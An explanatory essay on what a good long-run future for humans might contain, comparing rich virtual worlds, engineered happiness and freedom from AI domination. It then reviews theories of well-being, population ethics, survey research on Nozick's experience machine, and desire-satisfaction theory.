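# What a good long-run future for humans would consist of: rich virtual worlds, engineered happiness, and freedom from subordination to AI

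## The three designs and the theories of well-being that judge them

Most writing about the long-run effects of artificial intelligence is about what could go wrong. Philosophers and a few computer scientists have produced a smaller body of work on what human lives should contain if people build machines far more capable than themselves, keep them safe and govern them well.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the best-known recent book on the question, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a "solved world" in which technology and good government have removed every practical problem. Its inhabitants live in what he calls a post-instrumental condition, in which no practical purpose requires human effort because machines do everything better.

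This goes much further than the end of paid work. People who had only lost their jobs would still have reasons to jog, study and bring up their children. In his review of the book, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton picks out examples that show the difference (Hammerton 2024, *Deep Utopia*). In a post-instrumental world, tiny robots could condition a sleeper's muscles overnight, and brain editing could install a new skill without study. The Independent quotes Bostrom suggesting that even parenting might slightly harm a child if a machine could do it better. Bostrom calls losing one's job to machines "shallow redundancy" and the wider loss "deep redundancy".

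Some desires would still go unmet in a solved world. In the Clearer Thinking interview *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom gives the example of two billionaires who each want the largest yacht in the world. No amount of economic growth can satisfy both. But people in a solved world can no longer get more by working for it. Bostrom also assumes that they can change what they want and how they feel, which creates many problems for theories of the good life. He deliberately sets aside how to reach such a world safely.

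Older utopias are of limited help. The medieval Land of Cockaigne offered endless food and rest, which answered a peasant's complaints but would add little for people who already have enough of both. Bostrom remarks that people struggle to describe a utopia that even they would want to live in.

### One person, three days

Three designs for a good long-run future come up repeatedly. To see how they differ, we can imagine one person, Ruth, spending a day in each. The days are invented, but the features that matter come from people who proposed or discussed the designs.

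Ruth has lived for thirty years in a virtual harbour town. Last autumn she persuaded the council not to repair the breakwater, and the town then permanently lost nine boats in a storm. This morning she has to face the owners. A few are people who moved here from other virtual worlds, and the rest are software characters. Robots look after her body in a building she no longer thinks about.

A rich virtual world is a computer-generated environment with lasting consequences, challenges and usually other minds, in which a person could spend a life. In *Personal Universes*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) proposes a more solitary version, a private universe for each person, which a superintelligence (a machine intellect far beyond the human in nearly every field) keeps adjusting to that person's values. Such a universe could be as dangerous or competitive as its owner liked. Yampolskiy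 thinks users should probably forget that they are in a simulation. He also allows visits and shared universes, with a "divorce" option for people who stop getting along. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Bostrom suggests a fuller immersion, in which a person lives for a century as Napoleon, starting with birth in Corsica in 1769, with little or no memory of any earlier life.

Ruth could instead live in an ordinary house, in a future that people have designed around feeling. She walks through the woods at sunrise, happier than anyone alive today has ever been. Then her brother tells her that her speech for his wedding is dull. Her mood drops, she notices, and she rewrites the speech.

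The British philosopher David Pearce has argued for a future of this kind since the 1990s. In an interview (Raal 2025, *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*), he offers a rough scale: if human experience now ranges from −10 to +10, engineers might one day give people a range from +70 to +100. Ruth's low moments would carry information, as pain does now, but would still feel far better than any present-day peak. Pearce groups the possible methods into genes, drugs and electrodes, and prefers genes. His abolitionist project would remove the biological capacity for suffering from all sentient life, including animals.

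Other futures built for pleasure would leave out much of Ruth's day. Wireheading produces pleasure by acting directly on the brain's reward system, so Ruth could feel pleasure without the woods or the wedding. Hedonium is hypothetical matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of resources, and it would not include Ruth.

Her day in a future with no AI above humans is the most familiar. She wakes with toothache, sees a dentist whose software reads the scan, and spends the afternoon at a public hearing about the town's water. Programs have modelled the options, but officials choose among them and owe her reasons for their choice. If she and her neighbours find the reasons bad, they can vote the officials out.

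The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) makes the case for freedom from subordination to AI in *Friendly AI will still be our master*. He compares humans under a kindly superintelligence to the pets of kind owners. However well it treated them, he argues, its mere power to interfere with them at will would be domination. He concludes that people have strong reason to halt research that might produce such a machine.

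This design does not strictly require giving up the solved world as well. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that, given unlimited time, people could in principle get most, perhaps almost all, of the same abilities by writing separate software for each task, but he thinks AI is the realistic route. So Ruth's toothache would probably persist under this design, at least for a long while, though the design doesn't require it.

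### How far the designs combine

Virtual worlds concern what people do all day, engineered happiness concerns what they feel while doing it, and Sparrow's argument concerns who holds power over them. A society could adopt all three without contradiction. For example, Ruth could face the boat owners in her simulated harbour with a mood that never falls below +70, while human institutions control the machines that run the simulation.

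Pearce combines two of the designs. He told Raal that many of our successors will quite likely spend most or all of their lives in immersive virtual reality, and he sees nothing wrong with that once people have met their duties in the physical world. He likes raising people's baseline mood partly because it works in both virtual and physical reality. The EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *David Pearce* records his view that the abolitionist project is compatible with a diverse set of values.

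Particular versions of the designs do conflict, though. Yampolskiy's proposal needs a superintelligence to act as the "operating system" of the physical world and to divide resources among the private universes, which he lists as an unsolved problem. Ruth might rule her entire virtual world and still depend wholly on a machine she can't see. For Sparrow, that dependence is enough to reject the proposal. Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI* reports a reply to this republican argument from the philosopher Professor Luck, who thinks an AI that sought to give people as much freedom as possible, and interfered only for the right reasons, would not leave them less free. On Luck's view, Ruth's dependence need not rule the proposal out. Whether a virtual paradise counts as subordination therefore depends on an argument about freedom that has little to do with virtual reality. Hedonium is a simpler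 case, because if people converted the universe into it, they would leave no room for the other two designs.

### What makes a life go well

Comparing Ruth's three days requires an account of what makes a day good for her, which philosophers call a theory of well-being. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) defines well-being as what is good for someone in itself, as opposed to things like wealth that are good only for what they bring. Since Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), philosophers have usually sorted these theories into three families.

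Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. In the simplest version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* attributes to Jeremy Bentham, only intensity and duration count. If *h*(*t*) is how pleasant a person's experience is at time *t*, negative when it is painful, then her lifetime well-being is the sum of *h*(*t*) over her life.

The sum has an odd consequence. Offer a soul the choice between eighty rich human years and the life of an oyster with one faint, steady pleasure. However faint the pleasure, some length of oyster life gives the larger total. Many people say they would refuse the oyster at any length. Some hedonists accept the result, and others follow John Stuart Mill in holding that some pleasures are better in kind. (Hedonium is a much better deal than the oyster, since its pleasure is meant to be intense, but somebody who rejects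 the oyster for lacking everything except pleasure will have the same complaint.)

On a desire theory, Ruth's life goes well to the extent that what she wants comes about, even if she never feels satisfied or learns of it. Because people can want foolish things, some desire theorists give priority to wants about the shape of a whole life, or count only the wants a person would keep if she knew all the relevant facts. Parfit imagined a free and harmless drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, which the drug then satisfies. A theory that simply adds up satisfied desires would imply that people should take it.

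Objective list theorists say that some things besides pleasure and satisfied desires are good for people. Knowledge and friendship are common examples, and some theorists add autonomy, the capacity to form one's own aims and direct one's life by them. Critics find this view élitist because its defenders seem to be telling people what is good for them, whether they like it or not. One reply is a hybrid view, on which something on the list benefits a person only if she also enjoys or wants it.

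In ordinary life the choice of theory makes little difference. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, note that money, education and health help people on all three theories. They think this agreement depends on present conditions. A civilisation that could design minds could make "happiness machines", blissful beings without meaningful autonomy or growth, which a hedonist might regard as a triumph and a list theorist as an almost total waste.

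The standard device for pulling the theories apart is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person any experiences she chose while her body floated in a tank, and which he thought she should refuse. Ruth's three days do the same work less cleanly. A first set of verdicts looks like this:

| Design | Hedonism | Desire satisfaction | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich virtual world | Good if she enjoys it; simulation costs nothing in itself | Depends on whether she wants to do things or only to experience doing them | Good with real friends and real learning; poor if every companion is an empty character |
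| Engineered pleasure | The best of the three, if it works | Good if she wants it, doubtful if engineers installed the want | Pearce's version leaves room for the other goods; wireheading may crowd them out |
| No AI above humans | Valuable only through its effects on feeling | Good for people who want to govern themselves | Good if autonomy is on the list, though other items may suffer |

The desire column is the least reliable because human nature is malleable. Once engineers can rewrite Ruth's wants, they can satisfy her completely by making her want whatever she already has. Counting only informed wants doesn't fully solve this problem. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants most of all to count blades of grass at Harvard, and people still disagree about whether this is the best life for her.

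The hedonist's verdict on power is also unstable because it depends on how people feel. Sparrow says that people who lived at a machine's mercy might live in fear and would have a strong incentive to pander to it. A hedonist can object to that. But if the machine had engineered Ruth never to feel fear, the objection would disappear even though she would be just as dependent on the machine. Anyone who thinks something would still be wrong needs a reason from outside hedonism.

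### A good life and a good future

Even if Ruth's life were good according to all three theories, the future containing her might not be. Well-being is what is good *for* someone, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes it from other kinds of value, such as moral and aesthetic value. Welfarists hold that only well-being ultimately matters, but even they have to decide how to count it across many lives, including those of beings Ruth never notices.

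Yampolskiy would let the user of a virtual world play a king or a malevolent actor. He supposes that the other inhabitants could be "philosophical zombies", beings that behave like people but feel nothing. If they did have feelings, a user who enjoyed playing a tyrant would be committing a real atrocity.

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the general point with a future they call "Common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, wonderfully happy, free to do almost anything that harms no one, and living on an Earth where nature has recovered. They argue that this future could still lose much of the achievable value, for instance by treating digital minds as property or by being far smaller than it could have been.

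How much size matters depends on population ethics, the study of how to evaluate populations of different sizes. On the total view, a population's value is the sum of everyone's well-being. On a critical-level view, each life adds the amount by which its well-being exceeds some positive threshold, or subtracts the amount by which it falls short. A thousand people at level 100 have a total of 100,000, while a million at level 1 have a total of 1,000,000, so the total view favours the million. With a threshold of 5, the scores become 95,000 and −4,000,000, so the critical-level view favours the thousand.

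Sameness raises a further problem. Forethought's *The Saturation View* argues that if technology can copy minds perfectly, standard theories of population value recommend finding the single most efficient kind of life and producing it as many times as possible. Each copy might have a splendid life, but the essay proposes that variety matters as well. A follow-up, *The saturation view some responses*, explains that each near-duplicate adds less value than the one before, and the total approaches a limit. On that view, a future could go badly wrong even if it went well for everyone in it. This is a real drawback of the view, and people who think every loss must be a loss to somebody will find it hard to accept.

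### What evidence can settle

Evidence has many uses here, but no experiment will show which theory of well-being is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that every such theory ultimately rests on reflective judgement, even when its defenders draw on empirical evidence.

A thought experiment isolates one feature of a life, and a survey can then test whether ordinary people share the philosopher's reaction and whether that reaction survives a change of wording. Such tests matter because familiarity may partly explain the reaction. Pearce asks people to imagine meeting a civilisation that has already abolished suffering, and doubts that more than a tiny fraction would seriously urge it to bring suffering back. If people reject his future as a proposal but accept it as another civilisation's status quo, their first reaction is weak evidence about value. Surveys can reveal this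 pattern, but deciding which reaction is mistaken takes philosophical argument, which can show what a view implies and whether the person who holds it can accept those implications.

Laboratory and clinical findings can test the designs' factual assumptions, such as whether wanting a thing and enjoying it are separable in the brain, or whether people who feel little pain can live safely. If a reward electrode turns out to produce craving without pleasure, a hedonist should reject the electrode but has no reason to give up hedonism.

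Studies of how people use games, free time and superior machines today record real behaviour over long periods. But the people in them still have to earn a living and have an unaltered human nature, so it is hard to infer from these studies how people would live in a solved world. People will probably still disagree about value after all of this evidence is in. Reasoning about choice under disagreement takes that as its starting point, and can identify arrangements that people with different theories could each accept, as well as mistakes that none of them could later undo.

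## The experience machine and the surveys that test it

Nozick introduced the experience machine in a discussion of animals, to challenge the assumption that only an animal's felt experiences limit what humans may do to it. Other philosophers turned the case into an objection to hedonism and to every other theory on which only mental states make a life go well. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the objection seemed so strong that ethics manuals routinely presented hedonism as false because of it. That confidence weakened after about 2010, when researchers began surveying people on different versions of the case.

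### Nozick's case and the argument from it

In *The Experience Machine*, an excerpt from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) asks readers to imagine neuropsychologists who can give them any experience they desire. A user would float in a tank with electrodes on her brain while she seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend. She would pick two years of experiences from a large library, then come out for ten minutes or ten hours to pick the next two. Inside, she would believe everything was really happening. Everybody else could plug in too, so nobody would need her to stay outside.

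Nozick gives three reasons for refusing to plug in. First, people want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. Second, they want to be a certain sort of person, and he thinks there is no fact about whether somebody who has floated in a tank for years is brave, kind or witty. He calls such a person an "indeterminate blob" and says that plugging in is "a kind of suicide". Third, the machine confines its users to a world made by people and cuts them off from any deeper reality.

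Nozick then imagines two more machines to fill these gaps. A transformation machine would turn a user into whatever sort of person she wanted to be, and a result machine would produce in the world any result she would have produced. (The result machine is close to what Bostrom's solved world would offer everyone.) Nozick finds these machines disturbing because they would live people's lives for them.

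In a second version, from 1989, Nozick removed some distractions. The user enters for the rest of her life, friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines, and an optional random device can add uncertainty. He asked whether life in the machine would be the best life, or tied for best, and made clear that the alternative is not a life of torture.

Spelled out, the argument against hedonism has four premises:

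1. The machine offers better experiences than ordinary life, so if only experience made a life go well, entering would be better for the user.
2. When people set aside their duties to others and any doubts about the machine, the great majority would still rather live in reality.
3. The best explanation of this preference is that contact with reality matters to people for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of its mattering to so many people is that contact with reality is good for people in itself.

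If all four premises are true, experience isn't the only thing that makes a life go well. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) use nearly the same wording for premises 2 and 3 and argue that experiments have undermined both.

A few philosophers dispute premise 1. Ben Bramble argues that a machine couldn't supply the pleasures of love and friendship, which contradicts Nozick's description of the machine. Christopher Belshaw has a better objection. An unremarkable person who suddenly found herself rivalling Proust would think it odd, so the machine would have to change much of her mind, and the person enjoying the success might no longer be her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that readers should accept her survival as part of the thought experiment. Perhaps they should, but Nozick made that harder by comparing plugging in to suicide.

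### How many people refuse

Nozick presumed that most readers would refuse, and early tests support him. In August 2012 the philosopher Dan Weijers handed out survey sheets, each with one of seven versions of the case, in four first-year classes, two in marketing and two in philosophy. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, reports that 66 of the 79 students who read Nozick's 1974 version, about 84%, preferred reality. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, tested a shorter version, and 71% of their participants refused.

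Philosophers answer in much the same way. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, about 77% of the 1,642 respondents to the question "Experience machine (would you enter?)" answered or leaned towards no, 13% answered or leaned towards yes, and 10% gave some other answer. The wording makes this figure hard to use as evidence about well-being, because a hedonist could truthfully answer no for other reasons, such as having small children to care for. Bourget and Chalmers, in *Editors' thoughts*, say that perhaps they should have asked whether entering is rational, and that they left respondents to fill in the details of the machine.

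Philosophical training doesn't seem to help much either. In 2018, Guido Löhr gave several versions of the case to philosophers and laypeople, and the philosophers' answers were only slightly more consistent across versions. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople misread the case or ignored part of it. One philosopher chose reality because his girlfriend would be sad if he plugged in.

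A later test weakens premise 2. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) asked 140 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, to imagine being offered a permanent place in a machine in 2062. In the scenario, they had already tried a machine and found it vastly more enjoyable than ordinary life, with no illness or disability. Weijers told them to assume that the machines always work, ignore the effects on family and society, and say what would be best for themselves. Only 58% turned the offer down.

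That is still a majority, though not a vast one. Weijers considers this basically a clean version of Nozick's case. But the respondents were different people from the 2012 students, so better wording may not explain the whole drop.

### People who already live in the machine

Premise 3 has attracted more attention, because people may refuse the machine for reasons unrelated to reality. One possible reason is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) describes a field study of electricity customers, some with reliable, expensive service and others with cheaper, less reliable service. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of each group preferred the combination labelled as their own, and only 6% wanted what the other group had.

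Felipe De Brigard applied the same idea to the experience machine in 2010 by asking people to imagine they were already inside it. In his story, quoted in *A Response to The Experience Machine* (Ross 2022), a Mr Smith tells you that your brain was connected to an experience machine by mistake. Everything you remember came from a program designed to please you, and even the unpleasant parts were meant to lead to greater pleasure. You can stay and have your memory of the conversation erased, or return to your real life.

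De Brigard gave different versions of the story to groups of 24 undergraduates. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54% chose to return to reality when the story said nothing about their real life. That fell to 13% when they were told that in real life they were in a maximum security prison in West Virginia, and was 50% when they were told they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. In a follow-up, De Brigard added that life outside was "not at all like the life you have experienced so far", and 59% chose to stay in the machine.

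If people refused Nozick's machine only because they valued reality, most of them should have wanted to leave De Brigard's, at least for a life in Monaco, but half of them didn't. Each group had only 24 students, however, so a single student accounts for the gap between 54% and 50%, and each figure has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a figure of 13% for those who chose reality once they were inside, but this is the result for the prison version. The version with no details, in which 54% chose reality, is a fairer comparison with Nozick's case.

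Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that De Brigard's design didn't remove the pull of the status quo. The status quo favours reality in Nozick's case and the machine in De Brigard's. Together, the two cases show that something about the present life affects people's answers, but neither shows what they would say without that influence.

People's reason for staying need not be irrational, either. Basil Smith argued in 2011 that people who leave De Brigard's machine lose every relationship they have. Someone who stays because her husband is there, or seems to be, has a reason other than inertia. Smith ran a similar story with a more varied sample from two countries, stressing that participants who left would have to start life anew, and 71% chose to stay. De Brigard still attributes the choice to status quo bias, and in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025)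 he adds risk aversion and points to people who find meaning in the virtual environment Second Life.

Weijers tried to neutralise the status quo instead of reversing it. In his story, a stranger called Boris has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Boris must now choose one for the rest of his life, and he won't remember choosing. Weijers asked students what would be best for Boris himself, leaving aside his family and society, and 54.5% picked the machine.

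Weijers reached this figure in stages. Acceptance rose by about 16 percentage points when he rewrote Nozick's case to reduce irrelevant factors but still asked about the respondent's own life. It rose by about 12 more when the choice concerned a stranger, and by about another 12 when the stranger had already spent half his life inside the machine. Status quo bias matters, but even if it caused both of the later increases, it can't be the whole explanation, because the largest single increase came from reducing irrelevant factors.

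### Distrust, duty and other people

In the written reasons that Weijers collected, about 34% of the students who refused Nozick's original machine gave reasons that contradicted the scenario, such as a fear that the machine would break down. Another 10% objected that the machine seemed scary or unnatural, which Weijers counted as a sign of an overactive imagination. That classification is doubtful, because Nozick himself gives the machine's artificiality as one of his reasons for refusing.

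If we discard the refusals that contradicted the story, about 44 refusals remain against 13 acceptances, which is still more than three to one. So there would be a majority in Nozick's favour even without distrust of the technology, though a smaller one. This calculation assumes that people know why they answered as they did, and they may not. Matthew Silverstein argues that pleasure shapes the formation of all desires, including the desire to stay out of the machine. If so, people who refused would have a hedonistic motive even though they seemed to reject hedonism. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that pleasure explains the whole preference, but plausible that some people refuse partly to avoid the immediate distress of plugging in, although Nozick told them to disregard it.

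Films may also affect the answers. In *The Matrix*, machines have enslaved the people whose experiences they generate. A respondent thinking of that film might refuse to plug in because she objects to being subordinate to machines, not because she thinks pleasure needs to come from real events.

When Hindriks and Douven offered participants a pill instead of the machine, acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. The pill is a less alien technology, with no tank or electrodes, and it changes how the user feels without changing how she perceives the world. She would still see her actual friends, though she might feel happy even at a funeral. Either difference could explain why more people accepted the pill.

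Of the designs for the future, the pill is closest to engineered happiness, and the machine is closer to a private universe. The result suggests that people object less to altered feelings than to a false world. (Pearce's proposal should do better than the pill on this score, because he wants moods to keep responding to events.)

Duty is harder to remove. Nozick told readers that nobody would need them outside, yet some of Weijers's students still wrote that they had responsibilities to others. Telling people to ignore a duty doesn't stop them from feeling it, much as jurors can't always disregard evidence when a judge tells them to.

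In his 2018 experiments, Weijers therefore changed the facts of the story. He told 101 new respondents that all their family, friends and dependants had already entered machines. Respondents who stayed in reality would never see them again, while those who plugged in would at least experience enhanced versions of them. Acceptance rose from 42% to 68%.

This is the most informative of the results on rival explanations, because both groups were fairly large and a single change to the story shifted a quarter of the answers. It suggests that much of what people want from reality is to be with particular people. It doesn't separate love from duty, since the change removed both the people respondents cared about and the people who relied on respondents. Still, 32% chose a world without anyone they loved over a machine that would have given them convincing copies of those people.

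### Two lives with the same pleasure

Eden Lin proposed in 2016 that philosophers replace the question of whether people would plug in with a comparison of two lives that feel exactly the same from the inside, one lived in reality and the other in a machine. They would then ask whether one is better for the person who lives it. Hedonists must say that the two lives are equally good. If the real life seems better, a difference in pleasure can't explain why. A preference for the status quo can't explain it either, because nobody has to imagine leaving their current life.

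Roger Crisp had already described such a pair of lives. In one, a person writes a great novel and makes important discoveries, and in the other, the person only seems to. Nozick had made a similar comparison in 1989 that didn't involve a machine. He doubted that parents would wish their child a happy life in which critics only pretended to admire her work and her apparently faithful partner was having affairs.

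Rowland put a version of the comparison to 81 people on Mechanical Turk. He kept Boris but made the two lives equally long and equally happy. Seventy-three respondents said Boris should choose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant after all.

The survey had no option for "equally good", the hedonist's answer, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this omission a severe mistake. It is a flaw, but Rowland has a reasonable reply. He asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the seventy-three said the choice made no difference. People who saw no difference should also have split roughly evenly between the two options.

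A more serious difficulty applies to Lin's method in general. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*, call it the freebie problem. People in Lin's comparison can choose reality without giving up any pleasure, so anyone who thinks there is even a 1% chance that reality is good in itself should choose it, just as someone who doubts that a free raffle ticket will win should still accept it. A large majority for reality might therefore include many people who are almost sure that hedonism is true. Nozick's original case avoids this problem because people who refuse his machine give up pleasure.

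Side by side, the versions differ in what they offer and in where the person already is:

| Version | Where life is more pleasant | Where the person lives now | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's 1974 case | Machine | Reality | 84% |
| Mr Smith, prison | Machine | Machine | 13% |
| Mr Smith, no details | Not stated | Machine | 54% |
| Mr Smith, Monaco | Probably reality | Machine | 50% |
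| Boris, machine happier | Machine | Half in each | 45% |
| Boris, equally happy | Neither | Half in each | 90% |

A simple model fits these seemingly contradictory percentages. Let *P* be the extra pleasure in the machine, *R* the weight a person gives to contact with reality, and *S* the weight she gives to keeping the life she has, whether out of bias or love for the people in it. She enters Nozick's machine only if *P* > *R* + *S*. If she is already inside, she stays as long as *P* + *S* > *R*.

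In the Monaco version *P* is probably negative, because the real life sounds better than the simulated one. The students who stayed must have cared more about the life they knew than about reality and a fortune combined. So *S* was large for them, but they could still have given reality some weight.

Boris's history is meant to bring *S* close to zero. The choice in Weijers's version then depends on whether *P* is greater than *R*, and respondents split almost evenly. Rowland also sets *P* to zero, so any positive *R* is enough to favor reality, and nearly everyone chooses it.

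On this reading, most people give reality some weight, and about half give it less weight than a large gain in pleasure. Rowland calls the corresponding theory "Pleasure-Weighted Non-Hedonism" and thinks many people hold it. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience machines, conflicting intuitions and the bipartite characterization of well-being*, likewise argues that people judge these cases by calculating pay-offs and trade-offs. The freebie problem still applies to the last row of the table, so the surveys support a positive *R* less firmly than the 90% figure suggests. They don't support the idea that *R* outweighs everything else.

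### From what people choose to what is good for them

Even if people do care about reality for its own sake, the argument still needs premise 4 to get from their caring to the claim that reality is good for them, and no survey tests that step directly. Most people value wealth, for example, but someone who is indifferent to it isn't making a mistake. Nozick himself holds that a connection to reality is important whether or not people desire it, and that they desire it because it is important.

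A hedonist can offer a different explanation. People who lose touch with the facts usually suffer for it, so most of us learn early to value the truth, and the habit may persist in imaginary cases where it brings no benefit. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral concerns also interfere when people compare two equally happy lives, because the real novelist contributes something to the world and the simulated one doesn't. Rowland told his respondents to ignore the effects on society, but that may work no better than telling them to ignore duties.

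Stated choices are therefore modest evidence about value. They are strongest when people accept the story as written, give up something to get what they choose, and answer the same way after a change of wording that shouldn't matter. No version so far has met all three conditions. Smith also objects that people filling in a questionnaire can't think as they would if they really faced the decision. This is a good reason not to use the surveys to predict how many people would enter a real machine. The objection is weaker when the question is what would be good for them, since a calm reader may judge that better than someone frightened by a real decision.

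Most of these surveys concern one person's life, but in 2021 K. Inglis asked about a whole future. She described a machine that supplies constant pleasure, like the high from heroin, without any virtual reality, and a world in which every sentient being is connected to one. She asked participants at a Chinese university whether this was a good future that people should desire to achieve, and only 5.3% said yes.

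This is much lower than the acceptance rate for any of the machines that offer a rich set of experiences. It counts against wireheading and hedonium as futures that people would knowingly choose, at least among those she asked, but it is weaker evidence that such a future would be bad for its inhabitants. Some participants may have imagined boredom, even though the description rules it out, or recoiled from the comparison with heroin. Participants may also have treated the question of what everyone should have as a moral question about the world, whereas hedonism about well-being is a claim only about what is good for each person in it.

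### The machine and a rich virtual world

A person could refuse Nozick's machine and still want to live in a virtual world. Rodley (2025), in *The Virtual Society*, compares Nozick's machine with the "reality machine", a perfected form of present-day virtual reality that David Chalmers describes in *Reality+*. Both provide a simulated life apart from the ordinary one, but users of Chalmers's machine know where they are, act freely, meet other people and can leave.

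Knowledge comes first because much of the case against the tank concerns deception. Ruth knows that her harbour town is virtual. She could be mistaken about many things there, but she isn't living in the kind of dream Nozick describes. None of the experiments above tested this difference. Weijers and Rowland both told respondents that a user doesn't know she is in a machine, and De Brigard's Mr Smith offers to erase the one conversation in which the user finds out.

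The surveys have barely tested how much free action matters to people. In Nozick's tank, the user chooses her experiences in advance and, he thinks, makes no choices once inside. Ruth, by contrast, had to persuade her council to leave the breakwater unrepaired, and other people could have voted against her. Weijers changed this feature almost incidentally between two versions of Boris's story. In the 2011 version, a person in the machine "still made autonomous decisions". In the 2012 version, the person only felt that they made such decisions, and the story added that they didn't really do the things they experienced. With the first wording, 60% chose the machine for Boris, compared with 54.5% with the second. The drop fits Nozick's first reason for refusing, but with samples of this size it could easily be due to chance.

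Weijers's 2018 experiments varied who remained outside the machine, but in both versions each machine served one person, and everyone she met there was an imitation. Some of Ruth's neighbours are real people, so her friendships with them don't depend on whether software can care about her. Once their families had gone, 68% of respondents would accept even a solitary machine, which suggests that more might accept a shared one. Nozick considered a shared machine in 1989, with everyone floating in the same tank and receiving a matching piece of one illusion. He thought it might be less objectionable than a solitary machine, but still objectionable.

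Nozick's first version of the machine, from 1974, lets users out every two years, but his second never does. About 9% of the students who refused the 1974 machine wrote, in effect, that coming out every two years would be depressing. A person who knows she is in a virtual world wouldn't get that shock. She could leave to visit a sick parent and come back the same evening. Nozick had no objection to temporary use, which he thought might teach people something or give them acceptable pleasures in limited doses. More respondents would probably accept an offer they could withdraw from, since it commits them to much less than a permanent one, but none of these experiments compared the two.

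Familiarity with the technology may change the answers too. In Weijers's sample of 140, people more interested in virtual reality were more likely to accept the machine. But he tested many personal traits without correcting for the number of tests, and the link did not clearly reappear among the respondents whose families had already plugged in.

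## What it takes for a desire to be satisfied

Many people who refuse Nozick's machine say they want to do things, not merely feel as if they were doing them. Someone who holds a desire theory of well-being can accept that reason as stated. In the simplest version of the theory, Ruth's life goes better if she wants something to be the case and it is or becomes the case. The more strongly she wants it, the more she benefits. If it never comes about, her life goes worse.

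Whether a desire is satisfied doesn't depend on whether the person feels satisfied, as Heathwood points out in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014). Suppose Ruth wants her brother's marriage to be happy. If the couple loathe each other but pretend to be happy around her, she feels satisfied even though her desire isn't. If they are happy but she is convinced they are miserable, her desire is satisfied and she feels awful. Someone in Nozick's tank feels satisfied without getting what she wants, which is why his case troubles hedonists much more than desire theorists. Desire theorists have a different problem, which is that getting some of the things we want doesn't seem to do us any good.

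### Strangers, children and football teams

Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines meeting a stranger who has a disease believed to be fatal. Parfit feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. The stranger does recover, but Parfit never hears of it. If satisfying any desire a person has makes their life better, the recovery made Parfit's life better, and he finds that implausible.

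James Griffin made the same complaint more generally. Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, quotes his remark that desires "spread themselves so widely over the world" that many of their objects can't plausibly affect a person's own well-being.

Parfit's remedy, the Success Theory, is to count only desires about one's own life. He tests it on an exile who can't communicate with his children. If an avalanche kills one of them and he never finds out, his life has not gone worse, because his wish for their lives to go well was about them. But suppose his mistakes as a parent have left one child unemployable and turned another into a petty thief. He strongly wanted to be a successful parent and he wasn't one, so his life has gone worse even though he will never know. Parfit thinks this is true even if the children's lives only go badly after his death. The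 exile's ignorance already made no difference, and death only guarantees that he will stay ignorant.

The restriction seems to leave out too much. Heathwood's counterexample is a devoted fan who wants her team to win. Her desire is about the team, but it is hard to deny that the win is good for her. He has suggested that the test should be whether the person is aware of the outcome. The fan sees her team win, while Parfit never hears what happened to the stranger. If he did, it would be more plausible that he had benefited.

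An awareness requirement also has the awkward implication that if Ruth's husband has an affair she never discovers, it doesn't harm her, because she isn't aware that her desire for a faithful husband is unsatisfied. Defenders can reply that she is still worse off than a woman with a faithful husband. Nobody can be aware of something false, so Ruth can't be aware that her husband is faithful, and she misses the benefit that the other woman would receive. Many people will still want to say that the affair harmed her.

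### Informed desires and ideal advisers

Sometimes a person gets what she wants, knows it, and regrets it. Heathwood imagines longing for a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. The usual response is to count only informed desires, including any that a person would gain from vividly appreciating the facts. Heathwood prefers to keep the theory unchanged. He says that eating the pie is good in itself for someone who badly wants it, but bad overall because the allergic reaction will frustrate so many of his other desires.

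Informed desires can also be for things that wouldn't benefit the person now. Griffin observed that people who fully understood every option would want many such things. With a trained palate he might love caviar, but giving it to him today wouldn't benefit him. Peter Railton holds that anything intrinsically valuable for a person must connect with what she would find "in some degree compelling or attractive", at least if she were rational and aware. On this principle, the caviar does nothing for Griffin today because only a better-informed version of him finds it attractive.

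On Railton's version of the theory, what is good for Griffin is therefore what a fully informed Griffin would want his actual, uninformed self to have. This informed self, known as an ideal adviser, would presumably recommend something other than caviar. But the adviser might despise his ignorant former self and wish him ill. If we stipulate that the adviser wants only what is good for Griffin, the theory becomes circular, because it then explains what is good for Griffin by appeal to someone who wants just that.

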